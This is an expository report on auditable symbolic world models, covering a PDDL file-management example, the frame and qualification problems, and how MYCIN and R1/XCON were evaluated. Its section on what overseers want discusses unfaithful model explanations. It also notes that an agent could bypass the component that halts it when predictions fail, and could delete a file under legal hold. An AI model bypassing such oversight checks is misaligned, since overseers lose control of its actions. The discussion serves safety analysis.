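# Hand-built and learned symbolic world models for auditable AI planners

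## What a symbolic world model is and what it means to check one

A symbolic world model is a written description of the states a system can be in and how each available action changes them. Its author writes it as named facts and explicit rules, in a special-purpose planning language or ordinary program code, so that another person can read it line by line. Given the model, a starting state and a goal, a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from that state to the goal.

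*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a problem solver for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that had to push boxes and find its way through doorways. Planners still describe actions much as STRIPS did. For decades, people wrote symbolic world models by hand. Programs can now also learn them from recorded actions, and language models can draft them.

By contrast, the neural networks behind most current AI systems store whatever they have learned about the consequences of actions in numerical weights, which nobody can simply read. With a symbolic model, people who oversee an AI agent can inspect the description it plans from before it acts. How useful that inspection is depends on what anyone can establish about the model, and even a very small model shows the difficulties.

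### An office agent in PDDL

One example is a software agent that keeps an office's shared disk tidy by backing up and deleting files. It may delete a file only if the file has a backup and is not on hold. A file is on hold when the firm's lawyers have ordered everyone to leave it in place, perhaps because of a lawsuit. Weld and Etzioni (1994) raised a similar worry in *The First Law of Robotics*. They imagined a software robot that was told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and did so by deleting irreplaceable files that had no copy on tape.

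PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, has been the standard notation for such models since Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, defined it for a competition between planners. In PDDL the office looks like this:

```
(define (domain office-files)
  (:requirements :adl)
  (:types file)
  (:predicates (on-disk ?f - file)
               (backed-up ?f - file)
               (on-hold ?f - file))

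  (:action back-up
     :parameters (?f - file)
     :precondition (on-disk ?f)
     :effect (backed-up ?f))

  (:action delete
     :parameters (?f - file)
     :precondition (and (backed-up ?f)
                        (not (on-hold ?f)))
     :effect (not (on-disk ?f))))
```

A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false in a given state. This model has three predicates, and the question mark in `?f` marks a variable that can stand for any file. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which it makes true or false. The last block means that the agent can delete any file that has a backup and is not on hold, and that the file is then no longer on the disk. The `:adl` line specifies which level of the language the model uses. According to Linköping University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, the most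 basic level, named after STRIPS, does not cover negative preconditions such as "not on hold", so the model has to use a richer one.

All of this is the domain model, which covers every problem of this kind. The two action blocks form its action model. A particular job goes into a separate definition:

```
(define (problem clear-minutes)
  (:domain office-files)
  (:objects minutes contract - file)
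  (:init (on-disk minutes) (on-disk contract)
         (on-hold contract))
  (:goal (not (on-disk minutes))))
```

The `:init` line lists only what is true at the start, and PDDL treats every fact missing from the list as false. So the minutes have no backup and are not on hold, although no line states either. This convention saves a lot of writing, but if a clerk forgets to enter `(on-hold contract)`, the contract counts as not on hold rather than as unknown.

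Three predicates and two files make six facts, and so 2⁶ = 64 conceivable states. An action moves the system from one state to another by a fixed computation. In the textbook form that Bonet and Geffner (2026), in *Representation learning to act and plan*, review, each action carries a set of preconditions, a set Add of facts that become true and a set Del of facts that become false. If the preconditions hold in state s, the next state is

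s′ = (s \ Del) ∪ Add

For `delete(minutes)`, Del contains only `on-disk(minutes)` and Add is empty. A plan is valid if every action is applicable in the state where it occurs and the final state satisfies the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) takes this definition from classical planning.

The office plan is easy to run by hand. The agent cannot begin with `delete(minutes)` because `backed-up(minutes)` is false, but it can begin with `back-up(minutes)`, which requires only that the file be on the disk. That step makes `backed-up(minutes)` true. Since `on-hold(minutes)` is still false, the agent can then perform `delete(minutes)`.

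| | on-disk(minutes) | backed-up(minutes) | on-hold(minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | true | false | false |
| After back-up(minutes) | true | true | false |
| After delete(minutes) | false | true | false |

The goal holds in the last row, so the two-step plan is valid.

### The frame problem

Throughout that run the contract stayed on the disk and on hold, and the backup of the minutes remained after the original was deleted. The model has no line stating any of this, and in ordinary logic nothing follows about a fact that no statement mentions. The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without writing it all out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of an object that is painted and then moved. From one formula about painting and another about moving, logic alone cannot establish that the object keeps its new colour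 after the move. The obvious fix is to add a "frame axiom" for each property an action does not affect, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N of them. The office has two actions and three properties, which make six pairs. Two of those pairs are real changes, so the other four need axioms, and other files would need more.

Nilsson and Fikes had in mind a predecessor's system that needed axioms stating what each action leaves unchanged. After every movement of the robot, that system might have to prove that a box was still where it had been. In their own program, the description of an action names only the relations that the action affects, and everything else is assumed to stay the same. PDDL kept this convention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved.

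The solution does change what an omission means. Suppose the office's "backup" is really a live mirror of the disk, which copies deletions as well as new files. Deleting the minutes then destroys the backup too. Because the model above omits this effect, it wrongly predicts that the backup is still there.

### A valid plan with a bad outcome

We now remove one line from the model, the precondition `(not (on-hold ?f))`, and give the planner the new goal that the contract be off the disk.

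No plan exists under the original model, because the contract starts on hold and no action can lift the hold that blocks `delete(contract)`. Under the shortened model, the planner returns `back-up(contract)`, `delete(contract)`. Each step meets its preconditions, and the goal holds at the end. The final state still contains `on-hold(contract)`, but no precondition refers to it any more. In the actual office, the agent has deleted a document that the lawyers had ordered everyone to leave alone.

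Was the plan correct? That depends on what one compares with what.

Checking a plan against the model is mechanical. The validator in *SCOPE* (2026), a planning system that revises its own symbolic model as it runs, goes through a plan one action at a time. It confirms that the preconditions hold and that the objects exist and have the right type, then checks whether the plan has reached the goal. Any such program would approve the plan to delete the contract, and would be right to, because it can check the plan only against the model.

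A model can be checked against the written requirements. The office has a rule that no file on hold leaves the disk, and a reader who knows the rule can see that the shortened `delete` action omits holds. A program can find the same fault by listing every state the agent could reach. Under the original model there are six, because the minutes can be on disk without a backup, on disk with one, or gone, while the contract can only be on disk, with or without a backup. Under the shortened model there are nine, and in three of them the contract is missing while on hold. *Issues in Planning Domain Model Engineering* (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2016) treats a domain model as a formal specification and defines it as complete if every plan it yields is acceptable under the requirements and every acceptable solution is available as a plan. The shortened model fails because it yields an unacceptable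 plan. A model that required a director's signature for every deletion would also fail, because it would rule out acceptable plans.

McCluskey and colleagues add that listing every state becomes infeasible as models grow. A hundred files with three predicates each make 2³⁰⁰ conceivable states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. People checking large models have to rely on reading them, on proofs that avoid listing every state, or on samples.

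A model also has to be checked against the world. Even with the missing line restored, so that the model meets both of the office's rules, the agent can still go wrong. A lawyer may have ordered a hold by telephone this morning without anyone entering it in the records, or the backup may exist but be unreadable. The plan is then valid under the model, but the outcome is bad. Examining the model's text can't reveal these problems. Someone has to try restoring a backup, ask the legal department, or compare what the model predicted with what the disk contains afterwards. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) makes the same point about models written as programs. Once a program reproduces the declared rules exactly, any remaining error lies in the specification or in perception, the step that turns the world into symbols.

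In engineering, verification means comparing a model or program with its stated requirements. Validation means comparing the model, or the requirements themselves, with the world and with what people want. Course slides from UC Irvine summarize the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 definitions as two questions, "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" Guidance from DOT&E, the US Defense Department's office for operational testing, gives the example of a model that is supposed to add two numbers. Verification means checking whether it adds them, and validation means checking whether the model accurately represents the relevant part of the real world. The term is used differently in planning, where a plan validator compares a plan with a model, which is not validation in the engineers' sense.

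### Can and may

The missing hold is harder to catch than most modelling errors because the shortened model still describes the disk accurately. The disk can delete a file on hold, and the missing line stated a prohibition. Ghallab and colleagues wanted PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning what actions are possible and what they do. The office's model uses the same kind of precondition for physics (the agent cannot back up a file that is gone) and for permission (it may not delete a file on hold).

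The 1998 manual had a separate place for rules of the second sort. A domain could declare safety constraints, such as one that prohibits a software robot from deleting files that have no copy on tape. This example closely follows a constraint that Weld and Etzioni had worked out four years earlier. In their scheme, the planner tests each new action against every constraint before adding it to the plan. If the action would delete a file with no tape copy, the planner must archive the file first or refuse the action, even if a human ordered it. A similar constraint for holds would have stopped the planner from deleting the contract despite the missing precondition, because constraints apply to every action in the domain, including those added years later.

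Few planners supported safety constraints. ICAPS's *PDDL papers*, the planning conference's archive page, records that the version of the language for the 2000 competition left them out, along with other features that the competition had not used. Without safety constraints, an author must repeat the prohibition in the preconditions of each action that could break it. Someone who later gives the office agent a `move-to-archive` action must remember to include the precondition about the lawyers.

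### The qualification problem

A list of physical preconditions is no easier to complete. In *Circumscription*, the logician and AI pioneer John McCarthy gave the classic example of crossing a river by rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and of matching size, and however many conditions the author lists, a reader can think of another. This is called the qualification problem. For `delete`, the list might also require that the agent's account has the right permissions, that the disk is not read-only and that no other program has the file open.

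McCarthy's answer was to let a reasoner draw a conclusion by assuming that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand, and withdraw it if a new fact undermines it. He acknowledged that such a conclusion is a conjecture, whose correctness depends on whether all the relevant facts have been taken into account. A PDDL model makes a cruder version of the same assumption, that an action's listed preconditions are its only ones. The 1998 PDDL manual provides a flag for actions whose preconditions the modeler does not fully know. The planner may use a flagged action only inside larger procedures where it is sure to work.

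If the model omits a physical condition, such as the requirement that the file not be open elsewhere, the deletion fails and an error message appears, but if it omits a prohibition, such as a hold on the file, the deletion succeeds. Trial runs that record only whether actions worked will therefore show an overseer the missing physical conditions but can miss a forgotten hold indefinitely.

### How an action model differs from an expert system's rules

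Expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules of thumb to a case, also consist of readable statements. But their rules lead to conclusions about the case, while an action model describes what will be different after the agent acts. For example, an expert system for the office might contain the rule "if nobody has opened a file for five years and no client's name appears in it, the file is obsolete". Applying this rule classifies the file but doesn't change it.

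PDDL separates axioms from action definitions. According to its manual, axioms relate facts that hold within one situation, while action definitions relate successive situations. For example, an axiom could define `deletable(f)` as "backed up and not on hold", and a planner could use it to conclude that a file is deletable without deleting it. McCluskey and colleagues make a similar distinction about purpose, noting that planning knowledge is used to build plans, while other knowledge-based systems produce a diagnosis or a decision.

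A specialist can check a conclusion by comparing it with the case, but an error in an action model may not show until several steps later, because the planner uses the predicted result of each action as the starting point for the next. If `back-up` sometimes fails but is modeled as always succeeding, the plan can lose data when it runs `delete`, even though `delete` itself is defined correctly.

### What overseers want from a model

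An agent's own account of its plans is weak evidence. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that the rationale a language model generates need not reflect the computation behind its answer, so they judge agents by checking each action against a hidden PDDL model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues make a more ambitious case for explicit models in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, and argue that without a world model one can verify only which outputs follow which inputs. For example, one could verify that an agent never issues a particular command, but verifying that no document on hold is lost also requires a description of what commands do. Any such guarantee holds only relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world and that a model at least makes them explicit,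 so they want the model to be open to audit or to monitoring while the system runs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) extends this demand to learned models, which should be formally analysable as well as predictive.

In this report, a model is auditable if people can read it and test it, and if it governs what the agent does. A model is readable if the office's records manager, with a little help, could look for the line about holds and notice that it is missing. It is testable if its predictions are definite enough for a written requirement or an observed outcome to contradict them. The third condition is the easiest to overlook. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), an AI agent writes a program that models an unfamiliar game, and a separate component carries out the agent's plans, stopping as soon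 as the game departs from the model's prediction. However, the agent also has direct access to the game and can bypass that component. Similarly, an office agent with a flawless version of the model above could bypass it and delete the contract if it had an unrestricted command line.

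## MYCIN: medical rules judged by panels of experts

MYCIN was an expert system that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. A team at Stanford University built it in the 1970s, first for bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) and then for meningitis. Its rules were not a symbolic world model, because they led to conclusions about a patient but did not describe what a treatment would change. But they were explicit and hand-written, and the team spent years trying to establish whether they were any good. Anyone who asks specialists to validate a readable model is likely to meet the same problems the team did.

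### How MYCIN reached its advice

The original program had 200 rules, according to Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, and by 1978 it had almost 500. One of them, in plain words, was:

```
IF    the organism is gram-negative
AND   it is rod-shaped
AND   it is aerobic
THEN  it probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae (0.8)
```

"Gram-negative" describes how a bacterium reacts to a standard laboratory stain, "aerobic" means it grows in oxygen, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a family that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1. The doctors who supplied the rule used it to express how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

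Facts about the patient had certainty factors too. Suppose the stain is certain (1.0), the rod shape has a certainty of 0.8 and the growth in oxygen 0.6. MYCIN took the lowest of these, 0.6, and multiplied it by the rule's own certainty factor of 0.8, which gave the conclusion a certainty of 0.48. The team first tried to justify this arithmetic from probability theory and later conceded that the attempt was flawed. But *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in the team's later book about the project, reports that MYCIN's decisions hardly changed when two team members varied the certainty factors widely. A reviewer's time was therefore better spent checking the content of the rules than their numbers.

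MYCIN selected rules by backward chaining, which means starting from a goal and searching for rules that could establish it. Its top rule applied if some organism required treatment. The program searched for rules with that conclusion and found one about organisms that cause significant disease. Five further rules could establish whether an organism was significant. Under one of them, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body was probably significant. No rule could establish where a sample had come from, so MYCIN prompted the doctor for that information. Backward chaining limited its questions to facts that some rule needed.

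The rules came from discussing cases. *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the book, describes the routine. A specialist proposed a rule, and a programmer entered it and reran old cases to check whether it had spoiled any good advice. The specialist then tried new cases until something looked wrong, and they repeated the process. By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases of bacteraemia this way. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, notes that doctors could criticize a rule more easily when considering a particular patient than in the abstract. Their first versions of rules were often too general.

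The team had hoped that a specialist could write each rule without looking at the others, but some specialists wanted to see similar rules before choosing a certainty factor. They also sometimes had to understand how the program would use a rule before they could write it. The team had no tool for reconciling experts who thought in different concepts. Its best solution was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the rules coherent.

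### Two unblinded studies

In the first formal evaluation, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteraemia. The program's approval rating was just under 75 per cent. The team had wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90 per cent of cases before any doctor used it on patients.

*The Problem of Evaluation* acknowledges several faults in the study's design. The reviewers complained that they could not get a feel for a patient from a printout of the program's questions. They knew that they were judging a computer and seemed to hold it to a stricter standard than they would a human consultant. All of them worked where the program had been developed, although prescribing habits and bacterial resistance differ from region to region. Most seriously, nobody had put human prescriptions through the same review, so nobody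 knew how high a rating was possible.

A second study in the mid-1970s again used 15 patients with bacteraemia but had ten experts, five of them from outside Stanford. The experts received a small fee and the patients' charts instead of printouts, but some still took more than a year to return their forms. They again knew that the advice came from a computer, and one objected that it had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was. Although the team had considerably refined the rules since the first study, approval was again about 75 per cent. The team began to wonder whether doctors disagreed with each other so much that no prescriber could score higher.

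### The blinded meningitis study

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested that possibility. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, with the requirement that they include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student) then prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received served as a ninth human prescription.

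Eight specialists from other institutions judged ten prescriptions for each case. They received the prescriptions in random order and a uniform format, without being told that one prescriber was a program. Each evaluator wrote down his own treatment, then classed every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The first two classes both counted as acceptable.

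| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (range) | 34–50 (42.5–62.5%) | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

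MYCIN scored highest, at 65 per cent, while the nine human prescribers scored between 30 and 62.5 per cent. Its lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases, which is too little to show that it prescribed better. The study does support the claim that MYCIN's advice on such cases was about as acceptable as specialists' advice.

MYCIN did better than the doctors who had treated the patients when individual ratings were counted, but only tied with them when majorities were counted. One of the three cases in which it failed to win a majority was a 4–4 split over its recommendation of penicillin for a meningococcal infection. Four evaluators had also prescribed penicillin. The other four rejected MYCIN's choice and wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism.

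### When the experts disagree

The team counted MYCIN's advice as correct whenever it matched expert opinion, including cases where both later proved mistaken. They used expert opinion because the microbe the laboratory eventually found and the patient's recovery are both flawed measures. Scoring by the microbe alone rewards overprescribing, as the last column of the table shows. The doctors who treated the patients never missed a treatable microbe, but in eight of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough. Recovery is no better a measure, because some patients die despite the best available treatment and others improve despite the wrong one.

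That standard depends on how much the experts agree. In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the meningitis ratings, and *The Problem of Evaluation* gives his results. Three to five of the eight evaluators approved 53 of the 100 prescriptions, so those prescriptions had no two-thirds majority either way. On average, two evaluators gave the same verdict on a prescription 59.1 per cent of the time. The evaluators approved 428 of the 800 items they rated, and two judges who approved at random at that rate would agree about half the time.

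Letsinger looked for an explanation that would let him correct the scores. The disagreement was not explained by a few odd cases or prescribers, or by some evaluators being stricter than others. He found faint signs of different schools of thought, but they explained little. Some of the noise came from evaluators' own inconsistency. In 22 instances, an evaluator gave different verdicts on the same choice of drug for the same patient, perhaps because the doses differed, although evaluators had been told to judge only the choice of drug.

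He also scored the evaluators against each other, and their own treatments averaged 69.9 per cent approval. Even that figure may be too high, because evaluators could have looked at the ten prescriptions before writing down their own.

When experts disagree this much, the maximum score a system can get from their opinions is far below 100 per cent, and scores near that maximum cannot separate good rules from better ones. A rejected recommendation also does not necessarily mean that a rule is faulty. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases and expected more agreement on routine ones, but hard cases are where people most want advice. The previous section's definition of a complete domain model requires every plan to be acceptable, which assumes that somebody can decide what is acceptable. In the office example, the firm's lawyers can settle whether a file is on hold, but nobody had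 that authority over how to treat meningitis.

### Tracing a wrong diagnosis

Approval ratings also do not show which rule to change. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) presented TEIRESIAS, a program that helped a specialist find and fix the cause of a wrong conclusion.

In his example, MYCIN has identified *Pseudomonas* as a likely cause of an infection, and the specialist disagrees. TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible, rule 184, which weakly supports *Pseudomonas* if the organism has a certain stain, shape and response to oxygen and its broader category is unknown. The specialist accepts the rule but says MYCIN should have determined the category, which is Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displays the two rules that might have established this and marks the condition that failed in each. The specialist finds both rules correct and agrees that neither should have applied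 to this patient. A rule must therefore be missing, so TEIRESIAS prompts the specialist for one that would place this organism in that category.

The specialist types a rule with two conditions, about the kind of infection and the site of the sample. TEIRESIAS wrongly parses them as four conditions and displays its interpretation, which the specialist corrects. Once the new rule is in place, the category is known, and rule 184 no longer applies.

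Davis created this error himself by deleting a rule, chosen because its absence would show off many of the program's features. The session therefore shows how the method works, but not how well it handles the mistakes people really make. The program helps only after someone has noticed that a conclusion is wrong. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, the specialists working with the team never used the whole program routinely, though much of it went into later tools.

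### Checking rules without any patients

Some faults are visible in the rules themselves. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982) describes a program that looks for them. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe wrote the program for ONCOCIN, a successor to MYCIN that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes. ONCOCIN's rules had no certainty factors, which made them easier to compare.

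The checker looks for conflicting, redundant, subsumed, and missing rules. Two rules that apply in the same situation conflict if they give different results and are redundant if they give the same result. One rule subsumes another if both give the same result but the second has extra conditions. A rule is missing if a situation needs a result that no rule gives.

To find these faults, the program first groups the rules that set the same quantity in the same context. It then collects the conditions used in each group, lists every combination of their values and records which rules apply to each combination. The published example concerns the dose of cytoxan in a chemotherapy called CVP, after someone had added one rule and deleted another. The rules use three yes-or-no conditions, which make eight combinations: whether the patient's blood counts are good enough for an unreduced dose, whether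 this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether this is the first cycle after significant radiation.

| | Counts good enough? | First cycle? | First after radiation? | Rules that apply, and the dose they give | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | yes | yes | 80: 250 mg/m² | none |
| C2 | no | yes | yes | 667 and 67: 250 mg/m², reduced for low counts | redundancy |
| C3 | yes | yes | no | default rule only | none |
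| C4 | no | yes | no | no rule | gap |
| C5 | yes | no | yes | 82: 250 mg/m² or the previous dose, whichever is lower | none |
| C6 | no | no | yes | 600: as rule 82; 69: the same, reduced for low counts | conflict |
| C7 | yes | no | no | default rule only | none |
| C8 | no | no | no | no rule | gap |

Rule 76, the default rule, raises the previous dose by 50 mg/m² whenever the counts are good enough. It also matches C1 and C5, where it would give a different dose from rules 80 and 82. The checker reports no conflict because ONCOCIN tries a default rule only after all the ordinary rules have failed.

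In C2, rules 667 and 67 give the same dose. This duplication is harmless at first because ONCOCIN stops at the first rule that succeeds, but the rules will conflict if someone later corrects only one of them. In MYCIN, the duplication would have done harm immediately because the program would have counted the same evidence twice.

C6 is more serious because the patient's blood counts call for a lower dose, and rule 69 lowers it but rule 600 does not. The checker can't determine which rule is right, so an oncologist has to decide. Rule 600 may be the wrong one, because it gives patients with low counts the same dose that rule 82 gives patients with good ones.

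No rule covers C4 or C8, in which the counts are low and the patient has not recently had radiation. For each gap, the checker drafts a rule that fills in the conditions and leaves the dose blank.

Some rows are legitimately empty because the combination cannot occur. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe give the examples of pregnant men and alcoholic infants in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the article. The checker therefore reports possible errors for a person to judge. While the team was building ONCOCIN, the checker found rules that the oncologist had overlooked, as well as conflicts and redundancies that mostly arose because someone had filed a rule under the wrong treatment. One impossible combination led the team to see that several yes-or-no conditions were alternative values of a single condition. The programmers and the oncologists also found the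 tables much easier to read than the individual rules.

The method needs no test patients and no working program, so checking can start early. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes a later checker, for a Lockheed expert system, that also detects unnecessary conditions and circular chains of rules. However, the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no condition, and Suwa and colleagues already had to split large tables into smaller ones. A table with one rule in every row would also pass even if every dose were wrong. In the terms of the previous section, the method provides verification, and someone who knows the drug still needs to validate the doses.

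### What a doctor could learn from an explanation

The team expected doctors to reject advice that they could not question, so when MYCIN asked for a fact, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that needed it. A second WHY showed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion, and so on up to the goal. Typing HOW showed the rules MYCIN had used to reach a conclusion. These answers came from a record of the rules the program had applied, so they matched its actual reasoning, whereas a language model's explanation of its own reasoning may not match how it reached its answer.

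A doctor using MYCIN could find out, for instance, that its advice depended on a sample having come from a sterile site, and could object if it had not. It was harder to find out why a rule should hold. *Major Lessons from This Work* points out that MYCIN's rules generally had the same form whether they recorded a chance pattern at one hospital (such as more *E. coli* infections among left-handed patients), a cause (streptomycin can make people deaf) or a definition. The team stored an author and a justification with each rule, but the program could treat them only as text. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that such rules are condensed from models of disease, and that only this deeper knowledge, which the rules leave out, can support them.

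The order in which the program considered possibilities was also part of its medical strategy, but no rule stated it. For these reasons the team declined to publish the rules for doctors and students, explaining that they were "not readable as text". A reader could follow each line but could not work out how the program as a whole would behave.

Explanations also could not reveal common knowledge that nobody had written down. MYCIN once accepted McCarthy's statement that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, had come from a male patient.

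### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The team had planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and it retired the infectious-disease rules in 1978. The quality of the program's advice was not the main obstacle. *Major Lessons from This Work* concludes that "acceptability is different from high performance." Doctors had to type 50 or 60 answers per consultation, including some results that were already on other computers in the same building. They could not volunteer the facts they thought important and had to wait for the right question. The program ran only on expensive research machines, and it covered too few diseases to justify the cost. Doctors at a teaching hospital like Stanford's may not have needed help with antibiotics, and they did not want it.

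The project also lost medical funding and began to lose its doctors. Medical funders wanted a finished product, and after three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, the project won grants only for its computer science. Yu and colleagues attributed part of MYCIN's success to frequent revisions, which had added recommendations from journals that were not yet in textbooks. These revisions depended on the team's doctors. By 1977 the doctors were moving on to other work, and the revisions largely stopped.

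## R1/XCON: a rule base that changed every year

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built R1, a rule-based program, for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. It worked out how to assemble the computers that Digital's customers ordered, and the company later renamed it XCON. MYCIN's rules stopped changing when its doctors moved on, but R1 went into regular use in January 1980, and seven years later its maintainers were still changing about half of its rules every year. Digital tested R1 formally before relying on it, and later records show how quickly such a test goes out of date.

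### From an order to a computer

Digital let customers choose from a wide range of parts, so most systems it sold were one of a kind. An order for a VAX-11/780, one of its larger machines, might include incompatible parts or leave out something essential. Employees called technical editors found these problems and wrote instructions for the technicians who assembled the machine. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company, describes this step as a bottleneck that Digital had tried many times to automate.

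R1 took an order, added whatever was missing and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, recounts how he built it. A database held eight to ten facts about each component, and in 1979 the VAX had 420 components. The rules held the constraints on combining them. One rule, slightly shortened, was:

```
IF    the current subtask is putting Unibus modules into backplanes
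AND   the next module to place is a multiplexer for terminals
AND   it has no panel space yet
AND   a backplane of the right type has enough free slots
THEN  start the subtask of checking panel space for it
```

The Unibus connected the computer to its peripheral devices. A backplane is a set of slots for circuit boards, and a multiplexer lets several terminals share one connection.

R1 kept a description of the unfinished configuration in its working memory. In each cycle it compared the rules with that description and carried out one whose conditions held. This changed the description, so different rules applied in the next cycle. If one applicable rule used all the facts that another used, plus others, R1 chose the more specific rule. A subtask was finished once none of its rules applied.

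McDermott had expected R1 to need trial and error, with some rules proposing a step and others accepting or rejecting it, but it did not. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible ways forward at each, but R1 could always complete the order without undoing a step if its rules contained enough knowledge to choose correctly. McDermott calls this method Match.

R1's rules are closer to an action model than MYCIN's were, because each one has conditions on a state and changes that state. But the state is only a proposed design, and the rules mix facts about which parts fit together with decisions about what to do next. A planner given only the facts would search for a workable arrangement, whereas R1 relied on its developers to have made the right decisions in advance. R1 also did not check a component's position after placing it, so if a rule was missing, it could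 produce a faulty configuration without warning, and a person had to find the fault.

### Twice as much knowledge for special cases

The first version of R1 had about 250 rules and took three person-months to write. By April 1979 it could configure simple orders correctly. Judging from its mistakes on harder ones, McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed, and he suggested four or five more months would be enough. This became a commitment that by the end of September, R1 would configure at least 75 per cent of orders correctly and be easy to correct on the rest.

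Like MYCIN's team, McDermott collected rules by discussing cases. Configuration experts looked at R1's output and told him what was wrong with it. Each conversation produced several rules, one for the fault itself and others for related situations it reminded the expert of. By the end of September R1 had about 750 rules. McDermott had not expected the number to triple, and he remarks that R1 needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

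A model that handles ordinary cases well can still be far from complete, and even its author may misjudge how far. In April, McDermott thought R1 was half finished, but it had only a third of the rules it would have by September, when it was still incomplete.

### Fifty orders

In October and November 1979, Digital tested whether R1 was good enough to replace its human configurers. R1 configured the 50 most recently booked orders, and six experts examined the results. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. After every ten orders, they sent the faulty rules to McDermott and the faulty component descriptions to an engineer at Digital. The two corrected these, and R1 then repeated the failed orders along with the next ten.

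R1 made 12 mistakes, so at least 38 of the 50 orders (76 per cent) were configured correctly the first time. Ten of the mistakes concerned finer details than human configurers worked out. The experts thought R1 would probably do better than people, whose attention lapses. They concluded that at least one assembly plant should begin using R1 regularly and that others should follow as soon as possible.

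The test had some advantages over MYCIN's trials. It used real orders that nobody had hand-picked, and the experts had a more definite question to answer, because a set of parts either fits together and works or does not. But as in MYCIN's first two studies, the experts did not review any human work in the same way, so the comparison with people was only an impression.

The figure of 12 mistakes is hard to interpret because R1 was corrected between batches. The experts judged up to five versions, each on ten new orders. Repeating a failed order shows that the correction works for that order, but not how often the corrected program will fail on others. Any corrections made after the last batch went into use without being tested on new orders. McDermott gives only the total. A count for each batch would have shown whether mistakes were becoming rarer.

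Ten orders are also too few to measure reliability, so even a flawless last batch would not have shown that R1 rarely made mistakes. A program that gets one order in ten wrong will get ten in a row right about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and one that gets a quarter wrong will do so about 6 per cent of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). Digital was sensible to improve R1 by correcting it as they went, but to measure the result, the company would have had to leave the program unchanged and run it on a larger set of new orders.

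### What happened in the factories

The technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became R1's supervisor and checked its diagrams before technicians used them. During 1980, Digital introduced a form for reporting problems. From May to December, supervisors filed reports on about 40 per cent of orders. An engineer traced each one to a cause, and five causes were about equally common:

- a wrong component description in the database
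- a wrong rule
- a missing rule
- an error in the data that someone had entered
- a misunderstanding by the person who filed the report.

These results disturbed many people at Digital, who had expected R1 to configure at least 90 per cent of orders correctly soon after the validation. The first three causes were faults in R1's own rules or data. If each report concerned one problem, such faults affected about three-fifths of 40 per cent, or 24 per cent of orders. The 12 mistakes in 50 validation orders also come to 24 per cent. The match may be partly luck, since the average order had become considerably more complex by June 1980. Still, the error count before corrections was a better guide to R1's performance than the hope that correcting the known faults would remove most of the others. McDermott's explanation was that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

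In July 1980, a manager at an assembly plant complained that R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders, which made up about 20 per cent of all orders. McDermott was shocked, because this ability was one of the main reasons for building the program. But the plant assembled what it could from an incomplete order and contacted the customer about the rest, so it had no use for a diagram that included parts nobody had ordered. R1 met its written requirement, but the requirement did not match how the plant worked. This was a failure of validation, in the sense used in the first section, and people discovered it only when they tried to use the output. McDermott and two colleagues then changed R1 to configure such orders a second time without the parts that depended on missing ones.

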